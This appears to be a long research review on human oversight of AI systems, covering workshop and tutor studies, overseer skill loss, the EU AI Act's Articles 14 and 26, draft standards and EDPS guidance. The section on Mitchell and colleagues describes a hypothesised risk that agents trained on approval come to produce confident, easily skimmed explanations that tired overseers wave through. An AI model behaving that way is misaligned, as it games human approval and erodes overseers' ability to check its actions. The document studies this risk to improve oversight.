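| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding one's role; feedback | No "accept" button beside each test |
| Autonomous | Freedom over when to work; freedom over how to work | Tools to sort and group the tests |
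| Relational | Contact with colleagues; with the people affected; with the AI | A "Board of Shame" for sharing odd answers |
| Tolerable | A manageable load; a clear division of work between person and AI | The overseer asks the AI to regrade instead of changing marks herself |

Two groups left out the "accept" button because deciding on every test drew them back into grading. This is the opposite of an approval gate. With the refund agent, the clerk would look for patterns and check selected cases. That might suit small refunds, but a large payment that the shop can't recover still needs its own decision.

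The considerations are prompts for reflection rather than rules, and some conflict. Faas and colleagues note that a human-like or animal-like AI, such as the penguin one group designed to dance when a student's answer was good, may satisfy a need for company but also make people rely on it too much. Nobody tested whether the paper models helped people catch more grading errors. The framework rests on the assumption that people who find their work worthwhile will do it better, which is plausible, but four workshops could not establish it.

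### Three months overseeing a learning assistant

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) applied these ideas in a real job. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw a chatbot that helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to review at least five anonymised conversations a week and write feedback on how the chatbot should have behaved. The tutors read the conversations afterwards, so they could influence only later answers.

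The study used action research, in which researchers change a real situation and observe what follows. It had no control group. One researcher attended the tutors' twelve weekly meetings. The tutors took part in two workshops, after six and twelve weeks, and answered four questionnaires.

The tutors had few complaints about the workload or their freedom to organise it, but they found the reviews repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback made any difference. One objected that the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because a tutor's job was to help students. Their doubts about the feedback were reasonable. The lecturer wanted to check its quality before letting it affect students, so the team used it to change the chatbot only once, in week 9, when the researchers also introduced five new interface features.

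| Change in week 9 | What followed |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing conversations, for example by length | Tutors valued the control and could pick more interesting cases |
| A page for sharing conversations with other tutors | Tutors felt more of a community and wanted to include students |
| An inbox with comments on their feedback | Some found it useful but wanted comments sooner and more often |
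| A button to save conversations for later | Tutors discussed it little; one used it to get advice from colleagues |
| Messages to students | Tutors could respond directly to problems, but students could not reply |
| New instructions for the chatbot, based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors saw more purpose in the work but wanted regular updates |

Seven of the eight tutors' ratings of their own mastery rose between the two workshops. All but one tutor's ratings of contact with other people stayed the same or fell, even though tutors praised the sharing page. Faas and colleagues suggest that the page may have made tutors notice how little contact the work otherwise offered. The study tested six changes at once with eight people over only about three weeks of use, so it can't separate the features' effects from one another or from the pressure at the end of term.

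The tutors were unsure what the chatbot should do, a problem that also arises in other settings. One tutor realised that he had criticised something in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. An interface can show people that they disagree, but someone with authority over the chatbot has to decide what counts as a good answer. Similarly, if two clerks disagree about whether a customer needs a photograph to get a refund, the shop needs a policy.

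The filter may also lead tutors to choose the conversations that interest them and miss mistakes in dull ones. A shop could avoid this by giving its clerk some cases at random and letting her choose the rest. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many of the chatbot's mistakes the tutors found, so their study shows how to make oversight more bearable but not whether the changes made it more effective.

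### Bainbridge's irony and the loss of skill

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the work itself makes people worse at oversight. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of automation", which they summarize as saying that the more an automated system can do, the more its operator loses skill and awareness of the situation, and the less prepared she is to step in when needed.

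A clerk who handles fifty claims a day learns what a fake receipt looks like. If an AI agent takes over the ordinary claims, she gets less practice, but her employer still expects her to deal with the rare, difficult claims the agent can't handle. Those claims require the skill she now practices less.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. A tired overseer may approve an action because the explanation sounds confident and is easy to skim. If the developer treats this approval as a sign of success, the next version may produce more such explanations, which make careless approval easier. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has occurred in a deployed agent.

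The argument combines two kinds of loss. One is losing track of the particular work an agent is doing, for which the observational evidence is fairly good. The developer who struggled to change a font size had this problem, and 12 of the 21 developers surveyed for *Hedwig* worried about losing their understanding of their own code.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the developers' shortcuts as a sign that the ability to oversee diminishes. But Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed each developer once, so their study can't show a decline. The two papers share an author, Passi. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people were using AI to write, not overseeing an agent.

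A better test would follow people at work for a long time and measure their performance without AI before and after. Ehsan and colleagues came closer by studying AI use in radiation oncology for a year. Faas and colleagues describe that study's findings as mainly about harm to mastery and autonomy. This is consistent with Bainbridge's argument, but mastery in their framework also includes feedback and understanding one's role, so their description doesn't establish that staff became worse at the medical work itself.

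The tutors' reports further complicate the argument. Only one tutor's rating of mastery rose between weeks 5 and 9, and some fell, but the tutors attributed this to unclear goals and results they couldn't see, not to fading knowledge of statistics. Some said they learned something from reading the conversations, and one used them to reflect on his own teaching. The tutors also kept teaching and grading every week.

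This suggests that people lose skill mainly when they stop doing the underlying work, and that overseeing a system may do little damage if they keep practising. Mitchell and colleagues' phrase "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore too broad. But Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who develop their judgement by learning from an AI's answers may become less able to judge those answers independently.

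### Remedies and their evidence

Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to share responsibility for keeping overseers capable. They sort their remedies into six groups:

- **Deliberate friction:** the overseer records her own view before she sees the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
- **Choice of decisions:** software does the routine checks, and the overseer reviews related actions together or sees only those that need judgement.
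- **Monitoring of reviews:** the organisation watches for signs of inattention, such as ever shorter reviews, and plants known errors to see whether people catch them.
- **Training and practice:** overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI and learn to notice when their attention is fading.
- **Workload:** the organisation schedules breaks and shifts, and rotates people between tasks or between working with and without AI.
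- **Roles:** the overseer has the necessary expertise, does not gain from approving the output, and has no target for the number of approvals.

Friction has the most direct experimental support, from the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but similar measures failed in the study of psychiatric risk. Neither experiment involved an agent's actions.

Planted errors clearly work as a measurement, as Anthropic's dangerous prompts show. They may also work as training, though the evidence is tentative: programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after feedback.

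Mitchell and colleagues cite literature supporting rotation, breaks and skill practice, but present no trial with people who oversee agents. They label two of their monitoring ideas as new proposals. One is to check whether reviewers stop asking for evidence when the stakes rise, and the other is to check whether an agent's explanations become easier to skim as its overseer tires.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers may also adapt to the monitoring. A clerk who knows that quick approvals raise an alarm can leave each request open for a minute and then approve it unread.

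Skill practice takes time too, but a clerk who handles claims without the agent one day a week can also take over when the shop switches the agent off.

### Objections to the argument

The first of three objections that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that users must authorise an agent's actions rather than just read the pages a search engine returns, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. This explains why adapting may be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail. The experienced Claude Code users who approve less and interrupt more have adapted in some way, though nobody knows whether they interrupt at the right moments.

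Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary but, unlike others, do not expect them to solve the problem, because no interface can give a tired person rest or an unqualified person expertise. The tutors' experience supports this view, since new features made their work less monotonous but did not settle what the chatbot should do.

A third objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that rules already require oversight. They add that training on users' preferences can reward agreeable, confident answers, which people check least.

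Automated review raises a different challenge, because it doesn't require the agent to be trustworthy. Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies, but only as a supplement to human review. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer caught far more than the testers did and was not affected by fatigue. If that holds in ordinary use, breaks and rotation for human reviewers matter less for routine commands, because a model can review those commands.

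In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans. The company still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. People who follow this advice will still make the most consequential decisions but get less practice on ordinary ones, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

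## What laws and standards require and leave unspecified

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists hiring, credit scoring, medicine, education and public administration among the high-risk areas. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa have similar but less specific rules.

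Under the EU AI Act, a shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, but a bank's credit-scoring system is. Suppose a software company sells a bank a system that scores loan applications and recommends whether to lend, and a loan officer oversees it. Under the Act, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Article 14 mainly concerns how the provider designs the system, and Article 26 sets out the bank's duties.

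Neither article applies yet. The bank's system was due to comply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The date for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance, and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities.

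If a software company lawfully sells one copy of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without new obligations, unless it significantly changes the design. A bank could therefore install a system in 2029 that was not designed to comply with Article 14.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight measures to be "commensurate" with the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both. The overseer must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces the Act as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to this article.

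One aim of oversight is to understand the system's capacities and limitations and to monitor it for anomalies. Developers can support monitoring with tools such as an alert when the system rejects twice as many applicants as usual. The Act makes understanding a goal but sets no test of whether the person overseeing the system has achieved it. A loan officer may have read that the system is less accurate for self-employed applicants and still not recognise a case where this matters.

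Overseers must also "remain aware" of automation bias. The clause specifies no design feature for this, so a bank could arguably comply by displaying a warning about automation bias every morning, even if the officer then accepted every recommendation. Awareness may not help much anyway. In the Pakistani trial, doctors who had learned to evaluate a language model's output still did worse when its advice contained errors.

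The next ability is to interpret the system's output correctly. The Act mentions interpretation tools, which could include a panel that lists what lowered an applicant's score. But it refers only to the tools "available", so it doesn't clearly oblige anyone to build one. The bank could test its officers by asking them what each of twenty scores means, but the Act doesn't specify how many they must interpret correctly.

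The clause on disregarding, overriding or reversing an output is easier to turn into software. The officer needs a way to handle an application without the score, a field for a different decision, and a way to change a decision afterwards. The Act does not specify how long a decision must remain reversible or which of its effects the bank must undo. If a wrongly rejected applicant loses the house she wanted before the bank corrects its database, the correction won't get the house back.

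The last ability is to intervene in the system or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Engineers can build and test the button, but the safe state is only a goal, as it was for the refund agent. Stopping a credit-scoring system might leave applications in a queue, but stopping an automatic insulin pump could endanger the patient.

None of these clauses requires a person to approve every output. Article 14 requires something like an approval gate only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. National or EU lawmakers can waive this rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. An auditor can check the records for two names, but will find it harder to tell whether the second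 person looked at the match or just agreed with the first.

### The deployer's duty to assign competent people

Under Article 26, the bank must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and give them the necessary support. It can appoint a loan officer, keep a record of her training, and state in her job description that she may overrule the system. An auditor can check all of this, but the article does not define how much competence or support is necessary, or limit how many applications she must review in an hour.

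Some of the other duties on the European Commission's *Article 26* page are more exact. The bank must normally keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk covered by the Act, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities, though it still has to judge when this duty applies.

These duties do not address one of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight, which concerns the officer's motives. For example, a bank could appoint a competent, trained and authorised officer and pay her a bonus for every recommendation she accepts. The duties do bear on the other three conditions. Authority gives the officer causal power, competence and training help her understand the situation, and support might help her stay attentive, for instance if it includes enough time.

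All organisations that provide or use AI, including the shop, have a separate duty on AI literacy. The European Union used to require them to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, but the Omnibus only requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) describes the updates as small. However, an organisation can now cite a course it offered as evidence of compliance, whether or not anyone learned from it.

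### Standards still in draft

Technical standards are meant to explain how providers can meet their obligations. Once the EU's Official Journal publishes a standard for the Act, authorities presume that companies that follow it meet the obligations it covers (a "presumption of conformity"), according to Data Protection Report.

In early October 2026, the European standard on human oversight was still a draft. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had planned to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document, but the May 2026 draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging. Human oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. DIN, Germany's standards institute, published the draft of that part on 7 August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), with a public comment period until 7 October.

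The contents list that DIN published shows how the draft corresponds to Article 14:

| Ability in Article 14 | Related topics in the draft standard |
|---|---|
| Understand and monitor the system | Retrospective review, intervention after an alert, continuous monitoring |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Awareness of automation bias, and testing for it |
| Interpret outputs | Support for interpreting outputs, training material |
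| Disregard, override or reverse outputs | Functional requirements for each of the three |
| Stop in a safe state | Functional requirements for the transition to a safe state |

The draft has a separate entry on testing for automation bias, which is promising because Article 14 mentions only awareness of it. Other headings cover how quickly people must react, what happens when they are overloaded, and cases where nobody can intervene in real time. For biometric identification, the draft covers technical means of blocking unreviewed matches and ways to keep reviewers independent.

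A standard could set testable requirements on these topics, but the contents list doesn't show whether this one does. For example, a clause on reaction time could require the provider to prove that overseers have enough time to respond, or only to consider timing. DIN lists the draft as "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to set one reaction time for both loan officers and train drivers. It could instead require each provider to choose a time, justify it and test it.

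The international standards bodies ISO and IEC began a separate project in 2023. DIN's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) lists a draft from November 2025. The title describes the document as guidance, so it may help a designer looking for advice more than an auditor who needs requirements to test.

Companies can use the non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency. It goes through Article 14 paragraph by paragraph, using a system for granting public aid and a smart insulin pump as examples, and includes a self-assessment questionnaire. Its measures for awareness include a "forced error", presumably a mistake planted to see whether the overseer notices. AESIA accepts that it is often neither possible nor desirable for a person to intervene in every decision. It recommends stricter checks and governance for systems that people are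 less able to oversee.

### The assumptions that the EDPS rejects

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. In September 2025 it published a briefing on oversight in its TechDispatch series, EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The briefing does not interpret the law. It discusses a dozen common assumptions that the EDPS considers too optimistic, mostly with real cases, including these:

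| Assumption | Case against it |
|---|---|
| If a person makes the final decision, the decision is not automated | Police in Durham, England, often followed an algorithm's estimate of whether a suspect would reoffend |
| Overseers have working ways to override the system | Polish job advisers could formally change how an algorithm classified the unemployed, but had too much work and too little guidance |
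| Explanations improve oversight | In an experiment with 220 clinicians, simple explanations of wrong advice led to worse choices of antidepressant |
| Oversight makes up for a poor system | IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended unsafe treatments, and many doctors lacked the time or knowledge to challenge it |
| Overseers know what to do | Judges and police in the Basque Country often lacked the training to interpret a tool that predicts partner violence |
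| Overseers want to reduce harm | Staff on Australia's "Robodebt" scheme had targets for the number of debt notices, and many approved notices without proper review |

The Polish case is especially relevant to Articles 14 and 26. The advisers had the authority to override the algorithm, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. A bank could similarly give its loan officer an override button and then question her every time she pressed it.

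The EDPS chose these cases as illustrations, so they show that oversight can fail in each of these ways, but not how often it does. Some cases only loosely match the failure they are meant to illustrate. For example, to show that overseers may lack authority, the EDPS describes an advisory group that could not change how an algorithm adjusted British exam grades in 2020. That group advised the regulator and did not oversee individual grades.

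A study of 1,400 hiring and lending professionals by the EU's Joint Research Centre is stronger evidence. Some received recommendations from a fairer AI system and some from a less fair one. According to the EDPS, they were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. So adding an overseer may not protect a loan applicant from discrimination.

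### Measures for interfaces and operators

The European Data Protection Supervisor recommends interfaces that give the overseer control in time to react and encourage her to think critically, without overloading her with information or oversimplifying it. Even colour can lead her to accept a decision too quickly, so a large green "approve" button beside a small grey "reject" button would be a poor choice.

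The EDPS also recommends that systems display their confidence and explain their decisions. It partly acknowledges that this is hard to reconcile with its warning that explanations can create false confidence. For high-stakes decisions, it suggests using models that people can follow directly, such as a short set of rules, instead of adding explanations to a complex model. A loan officer could then check the actual rule that led to a rejection.

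Operators need expertise in the subject and enough time for each review. Their training should include examples of the system's failures and explain which errors matter most. For instance, blocking a legitimate payment annoys a bank's customer, while missing a tumour in cancer screening may be fatal. Operators must also be able to override the system without fearing consequences at work.

The EDPS then describes several procedures:

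- **Second reviewer:** a colleague either checks the first person's decision or judges the case without seeing it. The second version prevents the colleague from simply copying the first answer.
- **Attention checks:** the software occasionally tests whether the overseer is paying attention. At airport X-ray machines, it inserts images of fictional weapons at unpredictable times and immediately tells the screener whether she caught them.
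- **Sampling:** people review a selection of decisions, with more from risky or uncertain cases. This saves work, but the review comes after the decisions have taken effect, and nobody may notice an error in a case outside the sample.
- **External audits:** auditors check the operators as well as the software. One audit found that Spanish police followed a domestic-violence algorithm in 95% of cases, which could reflect a good algorithm or uncritical officers.

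Some of the EDPS guidance is as open-ended as the Act. For example, it sets an "intuitive" interface as a goal but gives no test for one. The attention checks are much more concrete because they specify what the software does and produce a count of what people miss. The EDPS recommends adapting oversight measures to the task and its risks, and offers no single model.

### Testing whether a system complies

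Langer and colleagues discuss two ways to test compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist with items such as "there is a stop button" and "the overseer has received adequate training". The bank could complete this checklist in an afternoon, but it would show only that the button exists and the training took place.

It can't show whether the loan officer would recognise when to press the button. To learn that, the bank would need a trial like the experiments on AI recommendations, in which people monitor the system for a set time while it produces some wrong outputs.

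Such trials are expensive. They require expertise in psychology or in how people use computers, and a result for loan officers may not apply to radiologists. Langer and colleagues also point out that it is unclear how often to repeat them, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two methods by running a trial when the checklist gives no clear answer. But a checklist can give a clear answer that is wrong, so high-risk systems may need a trial even if they pass the checklist.

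A trial also needs a standard to compare the result with. Suppose the bank plants 20 faulty recommendations among 400 ordinary ones, and the officer catches 12. With so few planted errors, her long-run catch rate could plausibly be from about 36% to 81%. Even if the bank knew the rate was exactly 60%, it could not tell from Article 14 whether that counts as effective oversight.

For some errors there is no agreed answer to compare the officer's decisions with. Fairness has several definitions, and Langer and colleagues note that a system cannot satisfy them all at once. The bank would have to choose a definition before it could count the unfair recommendations the officer missed.

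The bank could make testing cheaper by planting errors in everyday work, as airports do at X-ray machines, because it would gather results continuously instead of commissioning a new study each time. It would have to remove the planted cases before they affected a real applicant. The proposal by Langer and colleagues is a position paper that tests neither method, so it is unknown how well a cheap checklist predicts the result of a trial.

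### The case for open wording and the case against it

The main argument for open wording is that one law has to cover very different systems. A loan officer may have a day to consider a case, while an insulin pump may need to act within minutes. If the Act required human approval of every output, the pump would be useless and the officer might approve outputs out of habit. Even a fixed rule about stop buttons could do harm where stopping is more dangerous than continuing.

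Specific rules can also become outdated. Within months, Claude Code changed its default from asking a person for permission to asking a model, and a law that described the old permission prompt might no longer have fitted the product. Standards are usually easier to revise than laws. Feng and colleagues' proposal to regulate the interfaces of AI agents would face the same problem if legislators wrote the details into law.

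The argument against open wording is that companies can comply without reducing any harm. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant". After an accident, a company could describe whatever it did as the best option available. Vague rules can also hurt careful companies, especially small ones that have no compliance department and can't tell whether they have done enough.

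Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, criticise the use of the phrase "human in the loop" to make AI systems sound safe. They compare this to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate how environmentally friendly they are. In their view, the phrase makes sense for a robot whose operator receives its sensor data and sends instructions back. A loan decision usually has no such loop, because the result goes to the applicant and doesn't return to the system for correction.

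They also argue that the law can give companies a reason to claim that a person took part in a decision, because some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing". The EDPS instead recommends that when people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as though it made the decisions by itself, and oversee it accordingly.

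Wilson and colleagues suggest asking whether the person helps to train the system or to make decisions, what effect the person is supposed to have, and whether there is evidence of that effect. If a person in a decision process has no evident effect, they consider the claim of human involvement likely to be humanwashing. That goes too far if "no evident effect" includes untested cases, since few organisations have measured how many errors their overseers catch. Wilson and colleagues present no data on how common misleading claims are, and propose surveys and workplace studies of what the people involved do.

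Their questions are still useful, and legislators could require answers without prescribing a particular screen. The EDPS cites a proposal from Laux that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight. Under such a rule, the bank could still choose between an approval gate, a sample of cases and a second reviewer. But it would have to disclose how many wrong recommendations its officers had caught, so it could not claim that its oversight worked without having counted them.

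## What literature reviews find, and why they find little concrete guidance

A designer who finds the AI Act too vague could turn to literature reviews, several of which have recently covered topics close to human oversight. Their search methods matter as much as their conclusions, because a review can't show that stop buttons are rare if its search didn't cover them.

### What the reviews counted

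*Human-AI collaboration is not very collaborative yet* (2025) reviews experiments in which people make decisions with an AI system's help. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University searched five databases, found 3,770 papers from 2013 to June 2023, and kept 105. To be included, a paper had to show the interface and report an experiment in which participants completed a whole decision, not just rated the AI's advice.

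The researchers divided each experiment into actions, such as the AI predicting an answer or displaying an explanation, and the person requesting information, changing the AI's answer or making the final decision. They grouped common sequences of actions into seven interaction patterns. They concluded that simple patterns dominate, with little support for a real exchange between the person and the AI.

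This conclusion applies to experiments rather than products, and someone testing whether explanations help has good reason to keep the rest of the screen simple. The review is also a poor guide to oversight mechanisms, because the eight actions it names don't include stopping a running system or undoing a finished action. The closest is delegation, after which a person may be able to supervise how the AI decides. The researchers excluded studies of robots because a physical body allows more kinds of interaction, which also left out work on how people stop or take over a moving machine.

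*Insights into suggested Responsible AI (RAI) practices in real-world settings*, also from 2025, draws on 45 empirical studies and offers "how-to guidance" for people who manage AI in organisations. The preprint's abstract lists eleven areas of suggested practice, including harm prevention and accountability, but none is called "human oversight". The closest is "human-AI calibration", which presumably concerns how far people should rely on a system. Some of the suggested practices may also be untested.

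Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, looked for practical tools such as checklists, questionnaires and software. Their searches of Google Scholar and Scopus found 1,313 distinct papers, from which they selected 226 tools. They recorded whom each tool was for, which stage of an AI system's life it addressed, and whether its creators had checked that it was usable or effective.

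Only 82 of the 226 tools (36.3%) came with any such evidence. The paper reports 151 untested tools, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which matches its figure of 63.7%. A hypothetical case study or a test of the code was enough to count as evidence, so the number of tools that have reduced harm in practice is probably much smaller than 82. Untested tools may still be good, and Kuehnert and colleagues note that experts built some of them after wide consultation.

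Of the 82 validated tools, 78% addressed the work of developers, but only 11%, or about nine tools, addressed end-users. Kuehnert and colleagues define end-users as people who use an AI system's output in their work, so a loan officer would be one. About 23% of the validated tools covered deployment and 27% covered monitoring, the stages in which someone would oversee a running system. Two of the researchers labelled a sample independently and largely agreed on stages and roles. Kuehnert and colleagues report no agreement figure for which tools counted as validated.

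Kuehnert and colleagues excluded purely conceptual papers and advice such as "organizations should consider fairness", so vague principles do not explain the low share of validated tools. But they also excluded guidance they considered too narrow, such as a tool for one type of model at one stage. That rule could have excluded a detailed design for an approval screen.

*From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, is closer to the subject and reviews the oversight of AI in healthcare and in AI development. It describes early governance frameworks as offering "limited operational guidance", but this is a background remark and not the result of a count.

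None of these reviews counted designs for approval gates, stop mechanisms, takeover or rollback. They measured related gaps, and found that experiments use simple interactions and that most tools for responsible AI lack evidence that they work.

### Papers that assert a gap

Gaube and colleagues call oversight architectures poorly defined and the steps for implementing them opaque. This is an informed judgement rather than a measurement. It deserves some weight because it comes from twenty researchers in several disciplines, but they are also proposing a new framework, which gives them a reason to say that the existing ones are inadequate.

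Dhanorkar and colleagues describe most research on oversight as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of "mostly artificial verification tasks". They cite 14 works as examples but did not search the literature systematically, and they also use the claim to justify their own interviews with developers.

Their description fits much of the available research. Baum and colleagues' account of anticipatory oversight is conceptual, and the task of choosing ingredients from photographs of meals is artificial. Exceptions include the study that followed tutors for three months and the analysis of real coding sessions in *SWE-chat*. Several exceptions are recent, so the description may be going out of date.

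*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), which combines a literature review with industry interviews, cites another paper's complaint that the law requires oversight without any precedent for what it should involve. It also cites an argument that AI systems that are hard to oversee could count as defective products. If courts accepted this argument, the lack of clear guidance could become expensive for developers.

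### Why guidance might be missing

*Challenges of responsible AI in practice* gives five reasons why guidelines for responsible AI have had little effect: the guidelines are abstract, values conflict, success is hard to measure, many parties each build part of a system, and few people inside organisations advocate for the guidelines or are accountable for following them. *Responsible AI Practices* identifies four barriers, including a lack of power to act and organisational culture. Both papers collect explanations from the literature without testing them.

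Some of these explanations are about why people don't use guidance, which is a different problem from a lack of guidance. For example, an employee who has no authority to install a stop button can't follow even a detailed manual on stop buttons.

Inconsistent terms make concrete guidance harder to find, but they don't prevent anyone from writing it, so they probably don't explain a real shortage. The Johns Hopkins researchers argue that without a shared vocabulary, it is hard to compare designs or combine findings. Baum and Laux do classify the same approve-or-reject screen differently from Chiodo and colleagues, but an engineer can build that screen without choosing between the two classifications.

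It is less clear whether researchers ignore work outside their own discipline. Some catalogues suggest they do. For example, Heiland and colleagues describe 14 patterns in detail, none of which has a person decide on individual outputs. But Gaube and colleagues cite research on aviation and nuclear power, a 2020 NATO report on human control, and a 1978 report on controlling undersea robots. A count of citations between fields would be a better test, but none of these reviews includes one.

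Gaube and colleagues provide some evidence against another explanation, that oversight depends too much on context for general guidance to be possible. They describe oversight in four very different settings: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and diagnosis from head scans. In all four, someone can disregard or override a single AI output, and someone can switch off or suspend the AI. Three of the four also include logs for later investigation.

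Context affects who should intervene and how fast. A hiring manager can take an afternoon to reconsider an applicant, while a person with diabetes may have to respond to an alarm at night. But designers can reuse many of the same mechanisms across contexts.

Commercial secrecy may also play a part, but it is a better explanation for the lack of evidence than for the lack of designs. Dhanorkar and colleagues had trouble recruiting participants, which shows that developers hesitate to talk about their work, but not that companies hide their oversight designs. Anthropic and OpenAI publish detailed descriptions of their permission systems, and Feng and colleagues could examine the interfaces of 22 agents. Data on how many harmful actions users stop are much harder to obtain.

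Another possible cause is the lack of an agreed measure of success. *A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (McCormack and Bendechache, 2024) started from 971 papers and based its findings on 63 publications. It found many metrics for fairness but little research on quantifiable metrics for human agency and oversight.

Their search terms included "bias" and "fairness" but not "oversight" or "control", which may have produced part of the difference between the two subjects. Some of the criteria they collected for oversight are also questionable, such as users' satisfaction with a system and trust in it, which did not indicate good oversight in the meal experiment.

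Useful measures exist. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell real signs of trouble from harmless variation. In the cost model, d and f measure how well the shop's clerk does this. d is the rate at which she catches harmful refunds, and f is the rate at which she wrongly blocks good ones. But there is no agreement on how high d should be or how low f should be. Without that, it is hard to say that a design has passed a test, though a designer can still describe it precisely.

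Finally, much of the literature is older than today's agents. The Johns Hopkins search ended in June 2023, and Lu and colleagues' search ended earlier, so neither could have covered Claude Code's permission modes. The timing explains the lack of guidance on agents fairly well, but not the lack of tested designs for a loan officer, because banks used automated credit scores long before anyone sold AI agents.

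### Guidance under other names

Useful guidance may exist under names other than "human oversight", in which case the gap may be smaller than it looks. Engineers have long studied supervisory control, in which a person directs and monitors an automated system. Alarm designers work on how to get people's attention without overloading them. Researchers in usable security study why people click through warnings, a problem much like approval fatigue.

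Faas and colleagues point to a large body of research on overseeing automation outside AI. A main topic of that research is the trade-off between trusting a machine too much and doing all the work oneself. The graders in their workshops faced this trade-off when they began by marking every answer again. *Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025) examines how managers define oversight for AI applications from an operations management perspective. It appeared in an industrial engineering journal, where software designers might not look.

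The reviews' methods support this objection. Kuehnert and colleagues included only tools created specifically for responsible AI, which would rule out a guide to factory emergency stops, even one that explained exactly how to bring a machine to a safe state. The Johns Hopkins researchers excluded robots, and McCormack and Bendechache did not use "control" as a search term. All three reviews could have missed useful work even if the researchers applied their criteria perfectly.

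Gaube and colleagues cite other reviews that use different terms. One covers the monitoring of machine learning systems, another reliance on AI, and a third automation bias. A designer who searched only for reviews of "human oversight" could miss all three.

Guidance from another field, such as air traffic control, still needs adapting. Gaube and colleagues describe how controllers oversee AI tools that predict aircraft paths and warn of possible collisions. Each controller is responsible for one sector of airspace. Supervisors monitor how busy the sectors are and can split one with too much traffic or merge quiet ones.

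The refund shop could use the same idea. A manager could monitor the clerk's workload during the day and, if the agent sends more requests than she can read carefully, add a second clerk and divide the queue.

But the shop has to divide its requests carefully. Forty refunds to the same address would look suspicious to one clerk, but less so if two clerks each saw half of them. Air traffic controllers hand aircraft over to one another at sector borders, and supervisors watch across sectors. The shop would need something similar, such as sending all requests from one address to the same clerk.

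The way controllers check predictions is harder to transfer. Their software can compare an aircraft's predicted path with its actual position on radar, so a wrong prediction may become obvious within minutes. The shop may not learn that a claim was fraudulent until months later, if ever. A warning about a refund therefore has to be based on weaker signs, such as an unusual amount or a reused photograph.

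The shop's job is easier in one respect, because a refund can usually wait until tomorrow, while aircraft can't stop in mid-air for someone to consider a decision. An approval gate that would be dangerous in air traffic control may therefore be reasonable for refunds.

Gaube and colleagues also list more general differences between AI and older automation. Warning signs may be probabilities instead of clear faults, may change over time, and may be visible only across many cases. Fixing a problem may require new training data or a retrained model, which an operator can't provide by taking over the controls.

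The search terms therefore explain only part of the gap. Designers can learn a lot from older fields about workload, alarms and safe stops, but work in those fields can't show whether people catch a particular AI agent's mistakes or stop it in time.

### The framework of Gaube and colleagues

Gaube and colleagues try to fill the gap with a framework and a template that designers or auditors complete for a particular system. The framework has two layers. The task layer covers the task, the AI system, the people who use it, and the organisation's rules and procedures. The oversight layer covers the corresponding parts of oversight, which are its goals, supporting technology, personnel and organisation.

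The layers describe roles, not separate groups of people. A radiologist who uses an AI tool to read a head scan is part of the task layer. When she notices that the tool is wrong and overrides it, she is also acting as an overseer.

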